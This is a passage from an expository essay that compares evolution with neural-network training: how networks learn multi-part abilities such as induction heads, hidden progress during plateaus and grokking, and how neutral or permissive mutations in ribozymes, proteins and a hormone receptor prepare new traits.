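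In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 input variables to learn a sum of four terms, which were products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each new one. The second and third terms each added four new variables and took roughly d³ training steps, where d is the number of input variables. The fourth term added five and took roughly d⁴ steps.

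The general formula is still a conjecture. The proof covers only a particular family of targets, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. It also requires a two-layer network whose layers are trained one after the other, with an extra rule to stop the weights growing too large. The conjecture assumes that only a fixed, small number of variables matter and that training uses each example once. It also allows exceptions for targets whose coefficients happen to cancel.

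### Limits that selection and gradients share

To explain how complex mechanisms could evolve without unlikely events, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) developed a theory of which functions can evolve. In the theory, an organism responds to each possible condition with +1 or −1, and an ideal function gives the best response. The organism's performance is the average, across conditions, of its response multiplied by the ideal one, so a perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated set of responses scores 0. Mutation produces variants, and selection favours those that perform measurably better. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some scheme of mutation can get close to any function in the class with a population size and number of generations that grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs.

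Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted form of machine learning, as the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) recounts. The learner makes correlational statistical queries, in which it chooses a function and receives an estimate of the average of that function multiplied by the correct answer. It never sees the correct answer to any individual example. Measuring a mutant's performance is one such query, so evolution in this theory can't do better than a learner that uses them. Feldman's harder result was the converse, that evolution can match any efficient learner of this kind. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal functions that gradually change.

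Products of many inputs are not evolvable in this sense. Suppose the ideal response is x1x2x3x4 and an organism computes x1x2x3. Multiplying the two leaves x4, which averages zero, so getting three of the four variables right scores no better than getting none right. With 50 inputs, about a thousand trillion combinations could be the ideal one, and every wrong combination scores the same, so selection cannot favor partial progress before all the parts are present.

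Gradient descent faces a closely related limit. When the loss is the squared error and every example is new, the correct answers affect the average gradient only through their product with something the network computes, so the gradient is also a correlational query. Abbe and colleagues proved that for inputs of +1 or −1, any method limited to such queries needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as d^L. This matches the total computing time in their conjecture. Strictly, the limit applies to averaged gradients with added noise, and ordinary training on one example at a time can behave differently.

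Reusing data can get around this delay. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved that two updates on the same batch of examples let a network start learning many targets that should take far longer under the leap formula. The first update makes the network's responses depend on those examples. The second can use transformed versions of the answers, such as their cubes, which may correlate with the inputs even when the answers do not. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and a cubic target, a network trained on the same batch learned the relevant direction in two steps, while one given fresh examples learned nothing. The result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how much reusing data could help.

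Targets with certain symmetries remain hard to learn. For example, reversing the signs of two variables in a pure product leaves the answer unchanged, so no transformation of the answer can reveal either variable alone. Reusing data therefore does not remove the strictest kind of need for several parts at once.

The theory is a poor guide to actual speed. A task counts as efficient even if the time grows as d⁵, so two processes with the same formal limit can differ greatly in practice. Feldman's equivalence also allows any workable mutation scheme, including ones unlike real genetics. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, describe Valiant's framework as largely untested by experiment and begin to test it by simulating it on six classes of functions.

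### Taking apart an induction head

Researchers can test directly whether an ability needs several parts at once by supplying some of the parts and training a network to learn the rest. They have done this with induction heads, which help transformers continue patterns in their input. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head can find the earlier "Mrs" and copy what followed it.

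Continuing a repeated sequence takes two attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, finds a token whose mark matches the current token and copies that token to the output. It can't find the right token without the marks, and the marks don't help with copying unless something uses them.

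In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. The network saw two characters with randomly chosen labels, then had to label a new copy of one of them. With five possible labels, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The network soon learned to choose between the two labels in front of it, which raised its accuracy to 50 per cent, where it stayed for a long time. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

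To find the cause, Singh and colleagues repeated the training with some internal steps fixed at the correct result from the start. They used a network with a single induction head, so that only interactions inside one circuit could matter.

| Parts supplied from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
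| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a sharper jump lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Close to smooth |
| Everything except copying | Smooth, with no plateau |

The researchers concluded that three parts interact: the first layer, character matching and label copying. The network learns each part fairly quickly when the other two already work, but when it has to learn all three together, its performance plateaus and then jumps. A model that multiplied three lists of numbers behaved the same way.

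Using more kinds of character in the data made matching harder to learn, and using more labels made copying harder. Each change left the other part almost unaffected but still delayed the jump. Earlier researchers had focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy, so they could have missed one cause of the delay.

Language models provide similar evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues in which induction heads formed abruptly after the models had read between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Olsson's team then built the first head's function into the network's design. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. The speedup is what we would expect if the missing part had been causing the delay.

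### When gradual parts add up to a jump

The final network in Singh and colleagues' main experiment had several induction heads that did much the same job. The strongest could reach about 98 per cent accuracy alone, and so could the others combined. Barez and colleagues take this as evidence that a sharp transition can result from many heads that develop gradually and whose contributions add up.

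The heads' contributions add together, but the suddenness seems to come mainly from multiplication within each circuit. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one second-layer head to work throughout training, the network still had a plateau and a jump, whichever head they chose. Having more heads made the jump come earlier and provided spare capacity.

A network's answer can change suddenly even when its parts improve gradually and independently, if the answer depends on a threshold. Suppose eight heads each add to the score of the right answer, while another part of the network adds a fixed 4 to the score of a wrong one. If each head's contribution grows from 0.4 to 0.6, their total rises from 3.2 to 4.8 and the network switches to the right answer. A continuous measure would show smooth improvement here, as it did for some of the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. In the induction-head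 experiment, the loss itself fell sharply, so the choice of measure can't explain that jump.

A complex ability can also improve suddenly when it combines several basic skills that a model is learning separately. Nam and colleagues cite several studies of this, including work by Okawa and colleagues. If the skills work independently, the success rate on the complex task is the product of the success rates on each skill, like the score on a ten-token answer. But each skill is useful for other things and improves at its own pace, so learning never gets stuck. In the product of weights, by contrast, each part grows slowly because the others are weak.

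In 2023 Eric Michaud and co-workers went further and proposed the quanta model, in which a language model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or quanta, each learned abruptly. The language model first learns the skills that reduce its loss most. Suppose it needs the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k². After learning 10 skills, it lacks the skill it needs in 5.8 per cent of cases. After 100 skills the figure is 0.6 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 0.06 per cent. The overall loss falls smoothly because each jump is tiny compared with the total. Learning the hundredth skill, for example, fixes only 0.006 per cent of cases.

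In earlier work, Nam's team tested a simple version of this idea on a network learning many products of inputs, some of which appeared more often than others. They modeled each skill as a product of two weights and fitted the timing to the first skill alone. The model's curves closely matched when the real network learned the rest. However, the model started with every skill available as an input and only had to strengthen it, while the real network also had to discover the skills.

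Quanta are harder to identify in language models. Barez and colleagues describe a method that groups training examples by how their losses change over time. It found concepts that a model learned abruptly with no visible change in overall loss. But *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have to search for quanta after training, and often find groups that don't correspond to any recognizable skill. The quanta model also usually treats skills as independent, so it doesn't predict which ones a network must learn before others.

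### The order in which language models learn

Liu and colleagues tested whether models learn complex skills after simpler ones. They created 53 simple tasks, such as changing a verb to its "-ing" form or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, using copies saved at about 20 points during the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned when a model's accuracy first passed a fixed level, 80 per cent in the main comparison.

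Models learned the 91 tasks in a similar order. The correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Copying came first, and changing word forms, translation and multi-step reasoning generally came later. The orders were substantially less similar when Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, since a weak model can do that while still performing badly.

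The composite task also usually emerged no earlier than its components, in 54 of 76 cases. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three, so 29 per cent of cases violated the expected order. The three strongest exceptions all involved finding the first letter of a word. Some violations may occur because a model can use a skill within a longer task before it can pass a separate test of that skill, or because it solves the composite task in another way.

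The other 71 per cent are weaker evidence for co-requirements than they appear. Composite tasks are harder, so models would tend to learn them later even if they learned each task independently. A composite task that a model never learns also fits the prediction automatically. To show that a component is necessary, researchers would have to remove it or supply it early, as in the experiments on induction heads.

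Another result suggests that having the components isn't enough. Liu and colleagues predicted how a model would learn each composite task from its progress on tasks that produced similar internal activity. The predictions explained about 68 to 84 per cent of the variation on average, depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the typical error increased for every model, by an average of 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. Composite tasks seem to share a requirement that their components lack, perhaps the ability to chain steps together. If so, a model that already had the separate skills might gain many composite abilities at around the same time, once it learned to combine those skills.

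### How far the small-model results reach

The mathematical results depend on conditions that large language models may not meet. The product example has a long plateau only when several parts start out very weak. If three weights start at 0.5 instead of 0.01, the wait is under two units of time and the plateau practically disappears. The leap formula assumes that the inputs are unrelated and that only a few matter, but the words in a text are related in many ways. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have not fully established the connection between saddle-to-saddle learning and the way attention heads specialize in realistic transformers. They give a similar warning about grokking, in which a small network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training examples.

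Ordinary text may also make more of the intermediate steps useful than laboratory tasks do. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, tracking the previous token in the first layer helped little until the other parts of the circuit could use it. In English, the previous two words predict the next one better than the last word alone, so this step can help a language model even without the rest of the circuit. Similarly, the *gltA* mutation spread in Lenski's bacteria because it helped them grow on acetate, and only later made citrate use possible. If most parts of an ability are useful for something else, the final step can be short even when the ability needs many parts.

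Coincidence is most likely to matter in reinforcement learning. Suppose a task needs three unfamiliar steps, the model takes each with a probability of 1 per cent, and it earns a reward only for finishing. Its chance of success is again a product, one in a million. In principle there is a slope that would raise all three probabilities, but training can estimate it only from successful attempts. With 1,000 attempts per update, the first success would take about 1,000 updates on average. If earlier training had raised each probability to 10 per cent, each update would include about one success on average. Rewarding each step separately would also remove most of the wait, because the model could learn the steps one at a time.

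## Neutral variation as preparation for new traits

Unlike neural networks in training, organisms mostly acquire changes one by one, so a trait that needs several mutations may depend on some that had no effect on that trait when they arose. Those mutations could have spread by drift, or because selection favoured them for another reason.

### Kinds of hidden change

A neutral mutation has no effect on fitness. A nearly neutral mutation has an effect so small, roughly less than 1/N in a population of N, that whether it spreads or disappears depends mostly on genetic drift.

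Cryptic variation consists of genetic differences that do not affect a trait under present conditions but would after another mutation or a change in environment. It isn't always neutral, because the same genes may influence other traits that matter to fitness.

A permissive change has little or no visible effect on its own but allows a later change to work. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" for a feature that evolved for one use, or for none, and later gained a new one. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept animals warm before those animals could fly. The *gltA* mutation in Lenski's bacteria is another, since it first helped them eat acetate.

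A preparatory change happens much sooner, on average, if selection favours it. Suppose a particular mutation arises once in 100 million births. If it is neutral, the average wait for a copy that goes on to take over the population is about 100 million generations, whatever the population's size. If it raises fitness by 1 per cent in a population of a million, the wait is about 10,000 generations.

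### Many sequences with the same shape

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is a simple example of how genes can change while a trait stays the same. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of letter (A, C, G and U), and it folds back on itself as its letters pair up. G pairs with C, A pairs with U, and G also pairs weakly with U. The resulting shape strongly affects what the molecule can do.

In the RNA sequence GGCAUUCGUGCC, the first four letters can pair with the last four in reverse order, leaving the middle four unpaired in a loop. Suppose for simplicity that every sequence whose letters can pair at these positions takes this hairpin shape. Each pair can then be any of six combinations and each loop letter any of four, so 331,776 sequences share the shape, about 2 per cent of all sequences of that length.

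Single mutations connect many of these sequences. A G–C pair can become an A–U pair in two steps if C first changes to U and then G changes to A, because the intermediate, G–U, still pairs. In the opposite order, the intermediate is A–C, which doesn't pair. Changing G–C to C–G would break the pair whichever letter changed first, so the sequences in this example form 16 separate genotype networks, each with 20,736 members.

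The example sequence has 36 neighbours one mutation away. Sixteen keep the hairpin, while the other 20 break a pair and may fold into something else. Once a few letters have changed, the sequence has different neighbours, which may fold into different new shapes. A population that drifts through a genotype network therefore keeps its old trait while it gains access to new ones. In 1998 the theorists Walter Fontana and Peter Schuster used RNA folding to argue that long periods without visible change can end suddenly when a member of the population drifts next to a better shape.

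Genotype networks for quite different functions can pass close to each other. *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation* studied two ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. One cuts itself and the other joins RNA together, and their standard sequences differ by 67 mutations. But the researchers found a sequence for each function that had roughly normal activity, and these two sequences differed by only 14 mutations.

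### Going around a valley

A population can get stuck because every route to higher fitness crosses a valley of less fit genotypes, or because only a few of its many equally fit genotypes are one mutation away from a fitter one. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) call the first obstacle a fitness barrier and the second an entropy barrier. In their simulated populations of 500, adding a valley two mutations wide made the wait for an improvement 50 to 250 times longer.

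They also estimated how many genotypes a population explores along neutral paths in the time it takes to cross a valley:

V = (ν / w!) × (ln σ / μ)^(w−1)

Here ν is the number of neutral neighbours each genotype has, w is the number of mutations needed to cross the valley, σ is the population's present fitness divided by its fitness in the valley, and μ is the mutation rate. With 60 neutral neighbours, a mutation rate of one in a million and a valley 1 per cent deep and three mutations wide, V is about a billion. Doubling the valley's depth raises V to about 4 billion, but widening it by one mutation raises V to 2.5 trillion. Populations should therefore usually escape along neutral paths or, failing that, through the narrowest valley, even if it is deep.

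These are order-of-magnitude estimates for populations without recombination. For the neutral route to work, the population must also find a genotype that borders a fitter one in time. If only one genotype in a network of a trillion did, the population would probably cross the billion-genotype valley first.

### Experiments with stored variation

Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, tested whether hidden genetic differences speed up later adaptation. They started with a ribozyme that cuts a short piece of RNA. In each of two populations, they added about one mutation per molecule per generation for ten generations and kept only the molecules that could still cut. By the end, more than 99 per cent of the molecules they sampled had at least one mutation, yet both populations cut about as well as at the start.

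The researchers then made the target harder to cut by replacing an oxygen atom at the cutting site with sulphur. They compared the two populations that had stored variation with a third that started from the original ribozyme. Over the first five generations, one of the two improved about eight times as fast as the third, and the other about six times as fast.

In one of those two populations, much of the gain came from a combination of four mutations that more than doubled the rate of cutting on the new target. None of the four by itself significantly improved cutting of the old target, and one made it 33 per cent worse. Some molecules carried two or three of them before the target changed. After eight generations, 23 per cent of that population had all four, compared with 0.2 per cent of the population that had started without stored variation. The most successful molecule in the other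 fast population could cut the new target only in the presence of other, active ribozymes.

The eightfold and sixfold speedups are the largest at any point in the experiment, and only one population lacked stored variation. The faster populations had also undergone ten extra generations of heavy mutation. Stored variation clearly shortened the wait after the target changed, but the experiment doesn't show that it shortened the whole process.

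In 2019 Wagner's laboratory ran a similar test on proteins. It let populations of a yellow fluorescent protein accumulate mutations while selecting for yellow, then selected for green. Populations with this stored variation evolved fitter and more varied green proteins than populations without it, which converged on similar ones. Some of the stored mutations were neutral or harmful, but they allowed helpful mutations to arise in orders that would otherwise have failed, which made the outcome less predictable.

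Hidden genetic differences can also affect how far a function improves. Baier, Hong and colleagues evolved four related enzymes towards the same new function in *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes* (2019). One enzyme performed poorly at first but reached a significantly higher plateau than the others.

### Spare stability

Besides particular mutations, proteins can accumulate extra stability, which makes room for many different later mutations. Most random mutations make a protein less stable, so a protein that is barely stable enough to fold can't tolerate many of them, even if they would give it a useful new function.

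Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues (2006), in *Protein stability promotes evolvability*, compared two versions of an enzyme that had nearly the same activity and differed at 8 of 464 amino acids. Half the molecules of the less stable version unfolded irreversibly after ten minutes at 47°C, while the more stable version had to be heated to 62°C for the same effect. When both were randomly mutated at the same rate, 33 per cent of the less stable version's mutants still folded well, compared with 61 per cent of the more stable version's. For each version, the researchers then screened 8,160 pairings of a mutant with a new target chemical. The more stable version produced 13 improved mutants and the less stable one four. If both were equally likely to produce improved mutants, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time.

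The numbers are small, but a direct test supports the explanation. One mutation lowered the stable version's heat tolerance by 8 degrees but allowed it to act on the painkiller naproxen. The same mutation made the less stable version misfold.

The stable version got its extra stability from selection in the laboratory, and natural proteins may not often have so much. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* explains that a protein's stability usually drifts down to the lowest tolerable value if selection acts only on what the protein does. Large, varied populations are a partial exception, because more stable variants leave more offspring with working proteins.

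Some ancient proteins seem to have been more stable than they needed to be. According to *Thermostable ancestors enabled evolutionary diversification of promiscuous chemical defence enzymes*, the reconstructed ancestor of one enzyme group could withstand temperatures 13.5 to 22 degrees higher than comparable ancestors, and that group now has about four times as many working forms as related groups. Like the penguin evidence about diving, this evidence is weak because it comes from a single case.

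Protein stability can also slow the evolution of new traits. In *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability*, Strobel, Horwitz and Meyer (2022) altered the protein that phage lambda uses to attach to bacteria. Phages with the two moderately unstable versions evolved most readily to use a new receptor. Those with seven of the eight stable versions were significantly slower, because they first needed an additional mutation that made the protein less stable. Phages with two extremely unstable versions couldn't grow at all.

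### The history of a hormone receptor

The most detailed history of permissive changes comes from the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that switches genes on when it binds the stress hormone cortisol. Its closest relative responds mainly to other hormones, such as aldosterone, which controls salt balance in land vertebrates. The genes for both receptors arose when a single gene duplicated about 450 million years ago. The biologist Joseph Thornton and co-workers inferred the sequences of the ancestral receptors from those of living ones, then built the ancestral receptors and tested them in cultured cells.

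*Crystal Structure of an Ancient Protein* (Ortlund, 2007) places the receptor's switch to cortisol between about 440 and 420 million years ago. The receptor acquired 37 changes in that interval, and seven of them, in three groups, were enough to reproduce the switch in the ancestral receptor. The table gives the concentration of each hormone (in billionths of a mole per litre) that produced half the maximum response, so a higher number means a less sensitive receptor.

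| Changes added to the ancestral receptor | Aldosterone | Cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Switching pair | 161 | 16 |
| Switching pair and finishing trio | No response | No response |
| Permissive pair | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Switching pair and permissive pair | 200 | 2.9 |
| All seven | No response | 308 |

The switching pair reversed the receptor's preference. One of its two mutations bends the protein, which drastically weakens the response to every hormone. The bend also moves another part of the protein close to the hormone, where the second mutation allows a bond that cortisol can form and aldosterone can't. The second mutation has little effect without the bend, so the bend probably came first.

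The three finishing mutations eliminated the remaining response to aldosterone, but they destabilized the receptor so much that nothing could activate it unless the two permissive mutations were also present. Those two mutations had no clear effect on the ancestral receptor. Ortlund's team also found an older permissive mutation. Adding it to an earlier ancestor made almost no difference, but removing it from the receptor with all seven changes eliminated the response to cortisol.

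Later changes prevented a return to the ancestral function. Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton, in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (2009), took the cortisol-specific receptor from the end of the interval and reversed all seven changes, expecting to restore that function. Instead, the receptor no longer responded to any hormone. Five other changes from the same interval were responsible, and reversing those too made the receptor respond to aldosterone again.

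Those five changes would have badly damaged the ancestral receptor, but once the switching pair was in place they were probably neutral or helpful. When the researchers added them to the receptor with all seven changes, the cortisol concentration it needed fell from 308 to 27. Reversing them first does not improve the old function, so selection for that function could not easily restore it. Bridgham and colleagues argue that any other ways to restore it would be considerably more complicated.

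### How rare permissive changes are

In *Historical contingency and its biophysical basis in glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (2014), Harms and Thornton looked for other mutations that could have replaced the permissive pair. They started with a receptor that had the switching and finishing changes but not the permissive pair, made about 3,660 distinct random variants of it, and selected those that responded to cortisol. Four variants restored the response about as well as the historical pair did.

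However, none of the four could have come first, because three of them turned on the ancestral receptor even without a hormone, and the fourth disabled it. A permissive mutation has to strengthen the right part of the receptor, preserve the balance between its on and off states, and fit its shape both before and after the switch.

Making the impaired receptor more stable in general wasn't enough to restore its function. When Harms and Thornton stabilized it far from the site where the hormone binds, it became about ten times less sensitive to cortisol. Bloom's enzyme mainly had to stay folded, but a receptor must also switch on and off.

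Harms and Thornton conclude that fewer than 0.03 per cent of accessible variants are permissive and that the receptor's evolution depended on improbable events. Their evidence is strong for single changes, since they tested about 71 per cent of the amino acid replacements that one DNA mutation could produce. But the historical solution was a pair of changes, and their evidence for pairs is much weaker, since they tested only about 1,800 of roughly a million. Even at a frequency just under 0.03 per cent, nearly 300 other pairs could have worked. Each pair would still need two lucky events, as they point out, but the receptor's history would look less remarkable if hundreds of pairs could have worked.

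They also state that nobody knows how far the finding applies to other proteins. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* provides some evidence from a different protein family. Its experiments selected several ancestral proteins for the same new binding preferences, and mutations that worked in one ancestor could be incompatible with another.

### Drift or selection for something else

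Mutations that had no effect in cultured cells may not have been neutral in living animals, so the receptor experiments are weaker evidence that neutral change drives innovation than they are often taken to be. The uncertainty range for the ancestral receptor's response to aldosterone is 0.5 to 1.7, a more than threefold spread. Such a test could easily miss a mutation that raised an animal's fitness by 1 per cent, even though selection would favour it.

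Some hidden variation did spread for other reasons. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* investigated differences, invisible under normal conditions, in how a laboratory worm's egg-laying organ develops. One difference came from a variant of the gene *nath-10*. The variant also changes how many sperm the worms make and how fast they lay eggs, and it gives them a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. Selection may therefore have favoured it for those effects while its influence on the organ stayed hidden.

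Selection can even prepare organisms for conditions they have never met, if those conditions resemble old ones. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA shapes under goals that changed from time to time but always combined the same smaller goals. The simulated organisms then adapted rapidly to combinations they had not encountered.

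Drift probably matters most when selection has no immediate improvement to act on. Bloom and Arnold, in *In the Light of Directed Evolution*, report that laboratory proteins often adapt through a series of mutations that each help. When no single mutation improves the desired property, experiments always find plenty of neutral ones. Bloom (2007) showed in a doctoral thesis that drift through such mutations can significantly change a protein's side activities, which may later become useful.

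Harms and Thornton partly answer the objection about selection. Even if selection favoured a permissive mutation for another reason, it would be unlikely to assemble the exact combination that the new function needed, unless the two functions were related. The preparation for the new function would still be luck, but it would be more repeatable, because lineages that face the same conditions tend to gain similar helpful mutations, while drift changes each lineage differently.

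Researchers also find permissive changes by working backwards from functions that did evolve, so they miss neutral changes that led to no new function or prevented one. The existing cases are good evidence that drift can make an innovation possible, but not of how often it does. To find out whether a particular change was neutral, biologists would have to put it into the ancestral organism and measure fitness under the conditions of the time. They can do that with Lenski's frozen bacteria, but not with a fish that lived 440 million years ago.

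## Hidden preparation for new abilities in networks

Researchers can save every weight of a neural network at every stage of training, so they can test whether a change was neutral far more directly than biologists can with ancient proteins. Several kinds of change can occur while a test score stays flat. Weights may move without affecting the loss. Gradient descent may be building an ability that does not yet affect the score. Training for one purpose may produce skills that later training adapts to another. Only the first kind, movement that leaves the loss unchanged, resembles neutral evolution, and there is much less evidence that it prepares networks for new abilities than there is for the other two.

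### Movement that leaves the loss unchanged

Many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the output stays the same, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

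A genotype network helps a population because its genotypes have different neighbours, some of which have new traits. Swapping units in a neural network doesn't help in this way, because the rearranged network has the same neighbours in a different order. Rescaling changes the neighbourhood only slightly. If the output is a × b, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1, but adding 0.01 to b gives 1.01 from (1, 1) and 1.1 from (10, 0.1). After rescaling, the network can learn faster through b, but it can't compute anything it couldn't before.

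Batch noise doesn't scatter the weights at random along this kind of direction either. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab for one batch of examples, and η the learning rate. One step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, and multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − b²)

Noise makes the sign of g vary between batches, but g² is never negative, so small steps always shrink the imbalance between a and b. With η = 0.01 and g typically about 1 in size, the imbalance halves in roughly 7,000 steps. The noise therefore pushes the weights steadily towards balance, whereas a neutral mutation has no tendency to become more or less common.

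True drift, in which the weights take a random walk, requires a direction where the loss is flat on average but individual batches pull the weights different ways. Trained networks seem to have plenty of room for this. Gan and Isola cite work from 2020 that found straight paths of low loss between networks trained on different tasks, and Dailey and colleagues' language model kept its performance despite enormous movement in irrelevant directions.

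These connected regions are the closest counterpart to genotype networks, but finding a low-loss path doesn't show that training follows it, or that a network further along it would learn something new more easily. To show the latter, researchers would have to let networks drift at constant loss and then change the task, as Hayden and colleagues did with ribozymes.

A change to a network's weights can also affect individual tasks without changing the overall loss. Pretraining averages the loss over many kinds of text, so a change that improves arithmetic and worsens chemistry may leave the average unchanged. Such a change resembles cryptic variation, since a new task could expose its effects. Gan and Isola argue that training tends to end in regions where the overall loss is flat, but where the losses on individual tasks can vary greatly.

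### Progress during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on lists of 16 numbers. The transformer had to repeat the first number, then add each later number to the one before it and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 17. Every training step used 256 new lists, so the network had no fixed set of examples to memorize.

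The network soon learned to copy the first number. After about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its outputs matched the output that followed. The loss barely fell between steps 50 and 150, then dropped suddenly.

To solve the task, the network should attend only to the inputs that each output depends on. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of its attention that went to those inputs. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of the early rise happened while the loss barely changed. The network was making hidden progress towards the ability before its scores improved.

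They then intervened to see whether slow learning of attention was causing the plateau.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the right positions by 10 | Faster learning |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 | Longer plateau |
| Supply trained attention and embeddings | Much faster learning, no clear plateau |
| Supply trained embeddings or a trained MLP, without attention | Plateau remains |

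Gopalani and Hu always supplied trained attention together with trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The plateau remained when they supplied the embeddings without trained attention, so they concluded that attention was a major bottleneck. They don't know why the network is slow to learn it.

They found one of the same symptoms early in the training of real language models. During the plateau, the small network's internal states at different positions became nearly identical, with an average similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, the average similarity was about 0.93 after 150 training steps and 0.43 after 600. This is evidence that the two models share an early phase, but it doesn't show that later plateaus in language models hide the same kind of progress.

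Gradient descent strengthened the right attention pattern because doing so lowered the loss, if only slightly, so this preparation was not neutral change. A better biological match is a mutation whose benefit is too small to measure, as the benefit of an active *citT* nearly was in Lenski's founding strain. Neutral drift would change each lineage differently, while gradient descent should produce much the same preparation whenever the training is repeated, even if the timing varies.

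### Grokking and weight decay

Hidden progress first attracted wide attention through grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on part of an arithmetic table. The networks soon gave the right answers for the entries used in training but failed on the rest. After much more training on the same entries, they suddenly got the rest right too.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It represented each number by waves of a few frequencies and combined them using trigonometric identities. The researchers used this finding to build measures of the network's progress during training. One kept only the important frequencies in the output and measured how well they worked alone. Another removed those frequencies and measured how much the network's performance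 on its training examples suffered. Both showed the general method growing stronger while test accuracy appeared stalled. Test accuracy jumped later, as the memorized answers faded.

Weight decay, not drift, drove the change in Nanda and colleagues' network. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step unless the gradient of the loss offsets this. Once a network gets every training example right, the loss has almost no slope left, but weight decay still favours solutions that fit the examples equally well with smaller weights. Memorizing needs additional weight for each example, while a general rule needs the same amount however many examples there are. If memorizing takes 1 unit of weight per example and the rule takes 500, memorizing needs less weight with 300 examples, but the rule needs less with 1,000. In their experiments, the network did not grok without this kind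 of pressure.

Other researchers have since produced grokking without weight decay in different settings, so weight decay isn't the only possible cause. It is also a poor model for neutral evolution, because genes that aren't under selection accumulate mutations, while weights that don't affect the loss decay towards zero. A closer analogy is a population that loses a redundant gene through selection because carrying it lowers fitness.

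Gopalani and Hu trained without weight decay and with unlimited fresh data, so their network had no memorized answers to clear away. Hidden progress can therefore occur with or without grokking. In both cases, however, researchers knew what the finished solution looked like before they could measure progress towards it. Biologists who look for permissive mutations also benefit from hindsight.

### The same training on different models

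Skills that a model learns for one purpose may matter only when later training draws on them. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two pretrained models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models were trained on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

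Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate around step 30, as it increasingly checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working. It had done both more often than Llama even before the training. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts.

To test the idea, they first trained Llama on worked examples that included backtracking, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the worked examples reached wrong answers, so the improvement depended on the way of working rather than on correct answers. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30 to 35 per cent. In another test, further pretraining on mathematical text selected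 for these behaviours also let Llama match Qwen.

Qwen and Llama differ in design, data and much else, so the difference in outcome in the initial comparison could have many causes. The priming experiment changes one suspected cause and then repeats the later step, like restoring or removing the *gltA* mutation in Lenski's bacteria. It shows that these behaviours were enough to make Llama improve, but not that every model needs them or that they account for all of Qwen's advantage.

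For reinforcement learning on Countdown, the earlier training was potentiation. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and some text shows people checking sums and correcting mistakes, so learning these habits lowers the loss. Like the *gltA* mutation, these habits were beneficial rather than neutral when they arose.

### Restarting from earlier points in training

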